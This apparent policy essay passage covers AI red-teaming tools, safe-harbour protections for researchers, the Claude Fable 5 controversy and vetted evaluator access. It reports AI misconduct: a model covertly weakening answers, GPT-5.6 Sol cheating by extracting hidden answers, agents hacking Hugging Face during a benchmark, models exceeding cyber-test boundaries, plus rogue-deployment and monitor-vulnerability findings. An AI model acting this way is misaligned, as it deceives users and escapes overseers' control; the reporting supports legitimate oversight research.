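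Making tests more realistic was not always the best use of computing power. With a similar amount of it, the researchers found more concerning behaviour by running longer tests with many branches than by using critique refinement to add realism. They recommend the realistic tests mainly for cases where a model may be deliberately behaving well because someone is watching.

Petri is good for looking broadly at how a model behaves, but its auditor invents a new environment for each run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repeated runs of the same scenario hard to compare. Bloom addresses this weakness. The researcher describes a single behaviour, such as flattery, and a model generates a set of scenarios for it. The researcher can add variations to see how stable the behaviour is. Five scenarios plus two variations of each give 15 tests,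 and the judge scores the chosen behaviour along with evaluation awareness and realism.

Bloom's auditor still improvises during the conversation, so an identical transcript is unlikely. But other researchers can reproduce the setup, and Meridian Labs asks them in *Petri Bloom* to cite the full configuration with their results. In practice, researchers repeating a Petri or Bloom test need to run it enough times to see whether the averages agree.

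### What a modest audit costs

Petri is free, but users pay for the models it runs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current guide to the tool, says that the full set of more than 170 scenarios takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", but doesn't give a price. The developers have published enough about how Petri works to estimate the cost roughly.

Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and charge separately for text a model reads and text it writes. Petri conversations run for up to 30 turns by default, and Anthropic says transcripts often contain tens of thousands of tokens. Take one that grows steadily to 30,000. The auditor and target each have to reread the conversation at every turn, so each reads roughly:

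30 turns × 30,000 tokens ÷ 2 = 450,000 tokens

The judge reads the finished transcript once. The estimate below assumes that all three models cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written (assumed) | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 450,000 | 20,000 | $1.65 |
| Target | 450,000 | 10,000 | $1.50 |
| Judge | 30,000 | 2,000 | $0.12 |
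| Total | 930,000 | 32,000 | $3.27 |

Running 20 scenarios five times each on one model would therefore cost about $330. Running the full set of 170 once would cost about $560. A study the size of Anthropic's first one, with 7,770 conversations and five judges, would cost around $29,000. Discounts for repeated text could lower these figures considerably, while rollbacks and long hidden reasoning would raise them. A small university group can afford the first two, though perhaps not every time a new model comes out.

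Choosing a cheaper auditor is risky. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* calls a weak auditor the most common cause of disappointing results. The developers of the smaller rival tool partly disagree, warning that an auditor can also be too strong for the models it tests and push all their scores so low that the differences disappear. They also claim their tool uses about 1.7 times fewer tokens per run than Petri, which would bring the estimate down to just under $2 a conversation.

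These figures exclude the researcher's time. A 30,000-token transcript is about as long as 70 book pages, so nobody will read all 100 conversations from even the small audit.

### Tools for other jobs

Petri runs on Inspect, a general harness from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect users have to supply their own tests, but researchers who need an unusual test can build it without writing separate software for each company's models. They can then search and analyse the transcripts with Scout, a companion to Inspect.

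Most of the other well-known tools come from computer security. They test for ways an attacker could make a system leak data or produce something forbidden, and differ mainly in how much they leave to the user. NVIDIA's garak is a scanner that sends large numbers of prepared prompts to a model and checks the replies for known problems. Promptfoo generates attacks for a particular application from a configuration file and grades the answers. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components for attacks that unfold over several messages or use images and sound, but the user has to choose the components and write code to combine them.

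A newer kind of tool is meant to take over that work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an agent from the security company Dreadnode. The user describes what to test in plain English, and the agent selects from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs them, and sorts the findings by severity. If an attack fails, the user can ask the agent to try another.

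The Dreadnode team tested its agent on Llama Scout, an open-weight model Meta released in 2025, and reported that about 85% of attacks succeeded without any human-written code. They also say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. Both claims come from the company that makes the tool, and Llama Scout is not among the strongest or best-defended models of 2026. The test is decent evidence that a person without programming skills can now run a serious attack campaign, which is also why people disagree about how much such papers should disclose. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent would perform against a current frontier model.

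Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard covers more of the system around the model. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, divide that system into four layers and use a different kind of test for each:

- For the servers and other infrastructure, it uses more than 1,400 fixed rules to look for known flaws, such as a model server that anyone on the internet can use without a password.
- For the tools an agent can call, a language model reads the code and descriptions, because no fixed rule can recognise every malicious instruction.
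- For the agent's behaviour, another model talks to it over several turns and tries to make it reveal secrets or misuse its tools.
- For the underlying model, the software runs a large collection of jailbreaks and has a judge score the answers.

The fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they would be useless for deciding whether a model has given dangerous advice. The later tests use an AI judge, which can assess this, but any AI judge's verdicts are uncertain.

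That uncertainty is a weakness of open tools in general. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Jessica Ji works, reviewed 23 red-teaming resources, of which 18 could run tests directly. Most of the tools send fixed prompts through a fixed process, which poorly imitates a person who adapts to each reply. More than half use AI models to score the results. None had a built-in way for people to score them, and the review found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the AI scores were. Anthropic is unusual in reporting how often Petri's judges disagree. Many of the tools also lacked an active developer to add new attacks.

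Open-source tools also cover some risks better than others. *BLACKICE*, by Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, describes a package from the software company Databricks that bundles 14 widely used open-source tools. The paper's summary of what the package can test lists jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, false statements, manipulated inputs and malicious files, but not agents that deceive their users or evade oversight. An outsider looking for security flaws has many tools to choose from, while one worried about misaligned behaviour will depend much more on Petri and Bloom.

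### Who controls the tools

Critics can fairly ask how independent these tools are. Ten of the 14 tools in the Databricks package came from companies. Some of those companies, including Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, develop AI models, and others sell security products or services. Promptfoo was still listed under its own name in October 2025, but a company like that could be sold to a laboratory whose models its software tests. Petri came from Anthropic and AI-Infra-Guard from Tencent.

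A tool's owner can influence the results without falsifying anything, because most users will start with the default scenarios and scoring criteria, and whoever writes those decides what counts as a failure. Developers can also train models to do well on published scenarios, as they can with benchmarks. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it knows the test unusually well. New scenarios from Bloom or outside contributors make this preparation harder.

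Anthropic responded by giving up control of Petri and handing its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any laboratory, so that the industry would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute, which had already made the tool a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research.

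An open licence itself gives users some protection. They can read the code, look for bias in the judge's instructions and change whatever they dislike. If a new owner neglects the tool or stops publishing updates, users can keep using the last open version and develop it themselves. People have already built on Petri in ways its makers did not plan, as in *A multi agent extension for Petri*. When Meridian Labs moved to version 3, it left the code for version 2 available, so researchers can still check older results.

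However, the licence does not oblige anyone to share improvements. Anthropic had a filter for unrealistic tests when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but the public version of Petri had nothing similar until January 2026. During those months, Anthropic's researchers had a better tool than the people who might want to check their work. The nonprofit's control of Petri reduces the risk that one laboratory will shape the public version to suit itself, but laboratories can still build better private versions.

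Meridian Labs does not control the models either. A typical audit uses commercial models as auditor, target and judge, and their providers set the prices and decide what users may do. Petri can write the opening words of a target's reply to test whether the model continues in the same direction, but Meridian Labs has switched this feature off by default because many providers no longer allow it. Some providers also hide their models' reasoning, which makes the scores for unfaithful reasoning less reliable. Meridian Labs also warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so a researcher who runs Petri's harmful-request scenarios as published could lose access to the model partway through the test.

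## The case for broad researcher access with legal protection

Open-source red-teaming tools are of little use if a developer can close researchers' accounts for running them. Testers can only find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon by asking it, which developers' usage policies generally forbid. Supporters of broad access mainly want anyone who follows reasonable rules to be protected from punishment, even if the developer didn't invite them to test the model. Some also want researchers to get models with fewer safeguards, which is much harder to defend.

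Uninvited researchers have found important flaws in AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists many examples. Outsiders got past safeguards by using languages that are rare in training data, and showed that customers could remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the developer's own interface. The paper's 23 authors doubt that any company's safety team is large or diverse enough to represent everyone who uses its products. They also distrust invitation-only testing, because a company can favour testers who share its views. Their colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes.

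### How terms of use deter research

A developer's terms of service make breaking its usage policy a breach of contract, and the developer can close the user's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues compared the rules of seven companies in early 2024 and found an appeals process at only three (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). Several companies promised not to sue people who looked for ordinary security bugs, such as a way into someone else's account. Those promises mostly did not cover jailbreaks, hate speech and other misbehaviour by the model. Meta and Anthropic also kept the final say on who was acting in good faith.

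The paper describes only one case of account suspension in detail. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, had helped show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, because Midjourney gave no refunds and made it hard to open a new account by banning credit cards and email addresses.

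Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withhold most details to protect the researchers. Their evidence comes largely from informal conversations among people who do this work, and they acknowledge that it misses anyone too worried to start. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The paper therefore shows that suspensions happen, but not how often they happen or how much research the fear of them has prevented.

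That fear can also affect what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues say researchers have an incentive to test milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, and text instead of images. Some researchers share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many prefer Meta's Llama models, which they can attack on their own computers without risking an account. That preference makes sense for someone who needs the same account for other work, but it draws attention away from the closed products that millions of people use.

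### Two kinds of safe harbour

The 2024 proposal asks developers for two promises, because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose an account.

Under a **legal safe harbour**, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research. In the United States, the main legal risks come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The developer would declare the research authorised, waive any terms that conflict with it, and make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else brought a case.

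Under a **technical safe harbour**, the developer would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts for good-faith research, and not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer an open appeals process and restore any account it suspended wrongly.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. Neither promise would protect them from criminal charges, since only a government can decide not to prosecute. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and Longpre and colleagues want similar guidance for testing AI.

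Someone also has to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. The legal promise would cover anyone who followed the rules, so a student could claim protection, in court if necessary, on the same terms as a professor. Judging researchers by their conduct works for lawsuits because they come after the research. A company's moderation system has to decide much sooner whether to block an account.

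Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to handle that decision. In the first, universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of that access. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But a company could accept only a few partners and exclude its critics. In the second, the company keeps control of accounts but explains its decisions and lets independent reviewers hear appeals. Researchers could register their plans beforehand so that a reviewer could compare the flagged activity with the stated purpose. Companies would probably find this easier to accept, but a researcher could still be locked out for weeks during an appeal.

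Some researchers sought legal protection through a copyright exemption instead. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected it in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption would have removed one legal risk, but it could not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The decision therefore strengthens the argument for asking developers directly for protection.

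### Reporting what researchers find

Legal protection also has to cover reporting and publishing the results of a test. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks himself, describes the difficulties in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Each laboratory has its own reporting process, non-disclosure agreements can prevent publication, and the company that judges a flaw's severity has a reason to play it down. Standard security channels often exclude jailbreaks, so a researcher may not know whether a safe harbour applies.

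*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, addresses these problems. It calls for researchers to use a standard flaw report, and for developers to adopt clear legal protections and extend bug bounties, which pay people for finding security bugs, to other kinds of flaw. It also calls for a shared centre to coordinate the reports. Two of the 34 authors summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the proposed framework would also help outsiders track whether developers have addressed a flaw.

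The shared centre would be most useful for attacks that work on several companies' models, as fake chains of thought do. At present, someone who finds such an attack has to contact each developer separately and may get a different answer from each. A single centre could warn every developer before publication. It would need good security because it would hold a valuable collection of working attacks.

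Companies have adopted safe harbours unevenly. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Cohere's policy at the time allowed adversarial testing if testers reported harmful outputs immediately. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

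The wider industry had not caught up by September 2025. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors did not mention AI in their disclosure policies. Another 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them. The study covers many small software companies as well as the frontier laboratories, so researchers cannot use it to predict how OpenAI or Google would handle a report. It also found that vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involved harmful content, which a policy limited to conventional security bugs would not cover.

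HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, supported the 2025 proposals, as its staff explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* (Cohen and Sherrets). In January 2026 it published standard terms that any organisation can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). CyberScoop reports that the terms also cover research on safety and unexpected behaviour. However, they are voluntary and apply only to systems the adopter owns or controls. They resemble the legal safe harbour more than the technical one, because an exemption from the terms of service gives a suspended researcher good grounds to object but doesn't provide an independent review.

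Anthropic included an outside bug bounty in its tests of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which is the kind of expansion the 2025 authors wanted. But bounties reward people for finding the flaws a company asks about, so they do little for someone who wants to study a subject the company would prefer to avoid.

### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners. On Fable, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. If a request triggered a classifier in the ordinary app, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

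Anthropic's system card for Fable, the safety document published with the model, said that Fable would give weaker answers to some requests about developing frontier language models without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original text. To weaken an answer, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model by adjusting its activations, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. The restricted topics included software for the first stage of training, systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* incorrectly reported that the documentation did not disclose the restriction, which appears on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

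Anthropic feared that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company was uncertain how severe this risk was. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical restriction would avoid helping those most willing to break them. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

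Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected most strongly to the secrecy. In his Interconnects essay, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. He suspected the difference had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

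Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected related objections for Fortune. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy gave new support to people who regard AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the restriction would widen its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on machine learning.

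A hidden limit is worse than a refusal for anyone evaluating the model. Researchers can see from a refusal that a safeguard exists, but they may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for a lack of ability and publish a false result. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics raised this problem for academic benchmarking. The 0.03% figure is not very reassuring, because the affected requests would be concentrated among people who study AI.

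*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, partly defends Anthropic. It accepts that a company may stop others from using its product to build competing frontier models, even for partly commercial reasons, but calls doing so covertly a serious mistake.

Anthropic apologised late on 10 June, the day after the release. It told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and it replaced the hidden measures with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. API customers get a refusal with a stated category by default, but can choose to have Opus answer instead. Anthropic kept the restriction on AI development.

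Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the secrecy had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He could now at least test whether Fable was restricting his work. The visible classifiers still made mistakes. A journalist at Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking Fable "What is protein?" Anthropic had chosen broad coverage to launch sooner, and promised to make the classifiers more precise.

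Anthropic had secretly given some users a worse product but had not suspended or threatened anyone, so the 2024 safe harbour would not clearly have prevented any of this. A version written today would also need the developer to promise to tell users whenever a safeguard changes an answer. A short notice in the reply would be enough for researchers to keep the false result out of their data, and it need not reveal how the classifier works.

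### The order that removed Fable for everyone

On 12 June, two days after its reversal, Anthropic received a US export control directive ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check who was covered, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

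Red teaming apparently triggered the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that got Fable to help with cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, thought the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

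The government also has a case. Anthropic itself had decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous for the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the public effectively had that version. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of forbidden help. The two sides therefore disagree about how much a narrow jailbreak proves. The government's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders could not judge its evidence.

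Within two days, 54 security leaders and practitioners had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and adopt an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). The number of signatories later grew to nearly 150. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models.

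Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which it then fixed. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told the magazine that blocking foreign defenders could make the United States less safe because American banks also depend on the security of their partners abroad.

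The order created a new kind of exclusion for scientists, who could lose access because of their citizenship even if they obeyed every rule and had Anthropic's full support. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company keep serving Americans under a similar order, but many university research groups include people from several countries and could not easily work with these checks in place.

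The episode may also discourage people from reporting flaws. If researchers expect that reporting a narrow jailbreak will lead to everyone losing access to a model, they have a reason to keep quiet, and developers have a reason to invite fewer testers. Axios also reported that the administration was using the label "radical Democrat" for a security researcher who had helped Anthropic assess Amazon's findings. Developers' promises can't protect researchers from that kind of attack.

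On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had by then also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

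The government may eventually provide part of the reporting system proposed in the 2025 paper. Axios reported that the government was setting up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which would probably sort reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections. But the Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If the clearinghouse doesn't publish its reports either, it could help developers repair flaws, but the public would have to rely on independent researchers for information about them.

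### What current programmes give researchers

Outsiders can get access to Anthropic's strongest 2026 models in several ways, but most special access is meant for people using the models rather than testing them.

| Route | Who can use it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Any customer | Nothing; all the public safeguards apply |
| Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing | Vetted partners that defend critical software | Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards |
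| Mythos 5 for biology | Vetted users with specific beneficial projects | Anthropic opens up biological capabilities that it blocks in Fable |

Project Glasswing had recently expanded to about 150 more organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic also verify individual security professionals and relax some cyber restrictions for them. These programmes are valuable for finding flaws in browsers, banking systems and other software. But someone who defends a bank's computers has no particular reason to investigate whether Claude deceives its users. An independent critic of Anthropic may be well qualified to investigate this but have no critical software to defend.

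Developers offer research credits to a different group, academics and others who study the models. The savings can be substantial. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the small audit of 100 Petri conversations described earlier would cost about $680 with Fable as the target, roughly twice the original estimate. Credits pay for the queries, but they do not by themselves remove safeguards or protect the account. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues also found that access programmes often failed to tell applicants they had been rejected.

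Lambert wants another programme that would give academics and nonprofit researchers access to Fable without its restrictions on AI development. He considers identity checks a reasonable condition. This would meet his main practical objection, but Anthropic would have to decide which research was safe to support, and a method for training models more cheaply could help a competitor as well as a university.

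Publication rules also affect how independent a tester can be. The 2024 proposal would normally let researchers publish without the company's approval once the agreed confidentiality period ended, unlike OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-5 assessors. This would benefit the public considerably, even if the researchers had seen less of the model.

European rules push developers towards more outside testing, though mainly by qualified evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company that signs the EU's code of practice must have independent experts assess its models for systemic risks, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or the company cannot find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and must follow strict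 security rules. A doctoral student with an unusual idea would have trouble meeting those conditions.

Researchers also need lasting access to models. When a developer retires a model, outside researchers can't rerun experiments on it, and a study that compares old and new versions may lose its baseline. Longpre and colleagues therefore include continued access to an unchanged model among researchers' needs. Fable's absence caused a shorter disruption of the same kind, since an experiment that was half finished on 12 June had to wait almost three weeks. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that when Fable came back, some routine coding and debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8 instead. The second half of a coding experiment might therefore have measured a different model. Developers could reduce these problems by keeping old versions available to registered researchers,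 which would cost money but create little new risk if safer access rules applied to the more dangerous versions.

### Attackers who pose as researchers

Developers' main objection is that a safe harbour could also protect criminals. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can claim to be testing whether the model will give it, and the first few messages may look the same as real research. A company that has promised not to suspend researchers might hesitate to suspend the attacker, who could keep trying. Longpre and colleagues take this problem seriously and acknowledge that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about its effects.

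Identity checks are the simplest response. They make it harder for one person to open dozens of accounts and give the company someone to pursue if things go wrong. But a verified person can still have bad intentions, and a determined group can use stolen identities or recruit someone with a respectable job. The checks would also exclude people who need to remain anonymous. Fable's export order also raises the worry that a system that records nationality for safety reasons could later make it easier to exclude foreigners.

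Independent review examines the project as well as the person. A university can ask why an applicant needs thousands of harmful answers, who will store them and what the study will reveal. It also risks its own reputation if it approves a bad project. But few reviewers understand both AI and a field such as virology, and careful review takes time. Such review suits a planned study of a dangerous capability much better than a quick check of something odd that a user has just noticed.

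Protection after the fact avoids most of this delay. The researcher tests the public model with all its safeguards on, and has to justify the work only if someone challenges it. An attacker gains very little, because the protection does not unlock anything or cover malicious use. The company can still suspend a suspicious account immediately, provided it reviews the case quickly and restores the account if the researcher was following the rules. Records help with such a review. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although this means researchers have to trust the company with unpublished work.

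Protection that relies on a later review fails when the harm is too serious to wait for one. If an attacker obtains working instructions for a biological weapon, a later finding of bad faith will not undo the harm. A safe harbour does not create this danger, because the attacker could try the same jailbreak from an ordinary account, but removing the safeguards would. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. That is a strong reason not to give that version to everyone who claims to be a researcher.

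The objection is therefore much weaker against legal protection and fair appeals than against removing safeguards. Developers could offer protection and appeals to anyone who follows published rules, and review projects in advance if they need unusual volumes of harmful requests. They would still have to choose which researchers to trust with the few models and subjects where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

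## The case for deep access for a few vetted evaluators

Supporters of vetted access want companies to let a few screened people examine their most dangerous models and internal records, then report their conclusions to the public. They argue that many of the most important questions are about what happens inside the companies, which researchers cannot study with an open-source tool or a protected customer account.

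In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found this partly reassuring, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI's own monitoring had caught other incidents. A later model that misbehaved less could be more worrying, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would have to examine the company's internal systems to tell whether it had, and METR considers this impossible in a traditional pre-release test.

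The cheating also undermined METR's attempt to measure the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

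Other risks arise before a model goes on sale, because companies use new models internally first. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents inside four developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. That judgement depends on how each company monitors its own agents, which a customer cannot test.

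Companies are unwilling to publish much of this information, sometimes for good reason. A complete description of a monitoring system would help people evade it. A screened evaluator can read the description in confidence and publish only a judgement of how well the system works. METR checks the background and references of people it hires, and trains them with mock questioning about sensitive topics (METR, 2026). Within METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can generate or see its outputs.

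Vetting evaluators does not remove the risk of theft or accidents. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Testing a model with lowered safeguards can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in cyber evaluations run by two outside partners. Each additional organisation with this kind of access adds to these risks, which is a good reason to keep the group small.

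Giving vetted evaluators confidential access is worthwhile only if they sometimes disagree with the companies, and they do. Anthropic showed METR non-public material for a review of its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) published a critical review, which found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use, and METR thought the sample size, the questions and their framing made the results weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

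### The 2026 arrangements compared

Access varied widely during the year. The table covers seven arrangements, two of which also involved Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access and tokens.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they could see | Payment | Control over publication |
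|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and information on internal use and monitoring | METR unpaid | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but could not veto the report |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Before release in June | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought and answers to a questionnaire | METR unpaid | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
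| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation | Three researchers, six days on site | Records of the agents' activity | METR unpaid; OpenAI covered the cost of the models used | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Two researchers, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | METR unpaid | Only a broad summary is public, and OpenAI could redact it |
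| Accenture at Anthropic | Announced in September, with investment planned over five years | Access "comparable to an employee's" | Anthropic pays | Still unsettled when announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, announced in October | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR unpaid | METR decides; Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Announced in November; four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor | METR unpaid | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

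METR had more editorial freedom with the Frontier Risk Report than under earlier agreements. It wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report without needing approval for the whole. But any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It wanted to stay on good terms with them. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can reasonably trust those about the industry, but they will learn little about which company is the most careful.

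OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to catch confidential information, not to vet conclusions about safety, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

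The summer pilot at OpenAI gave evaluators deeper access. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR employee had also found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring during three weeks there in March. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that they had not verified the fixes.

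OpenAI received a 61-page report from this pilot, while the public received a summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The pilot probably made OpenAI's systems safer, since the company says the findings helped it strengthen them, but no outsider has confirmed that the fixes work.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

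In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate. Their researchers planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

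The gaps show why an investigation needs time as well as access. A team that left after the planned two days would have written its report from incomplete records. Noticing the gaps also required people who knew the material well, and they had to rely on OpenAI to supply what was missing.

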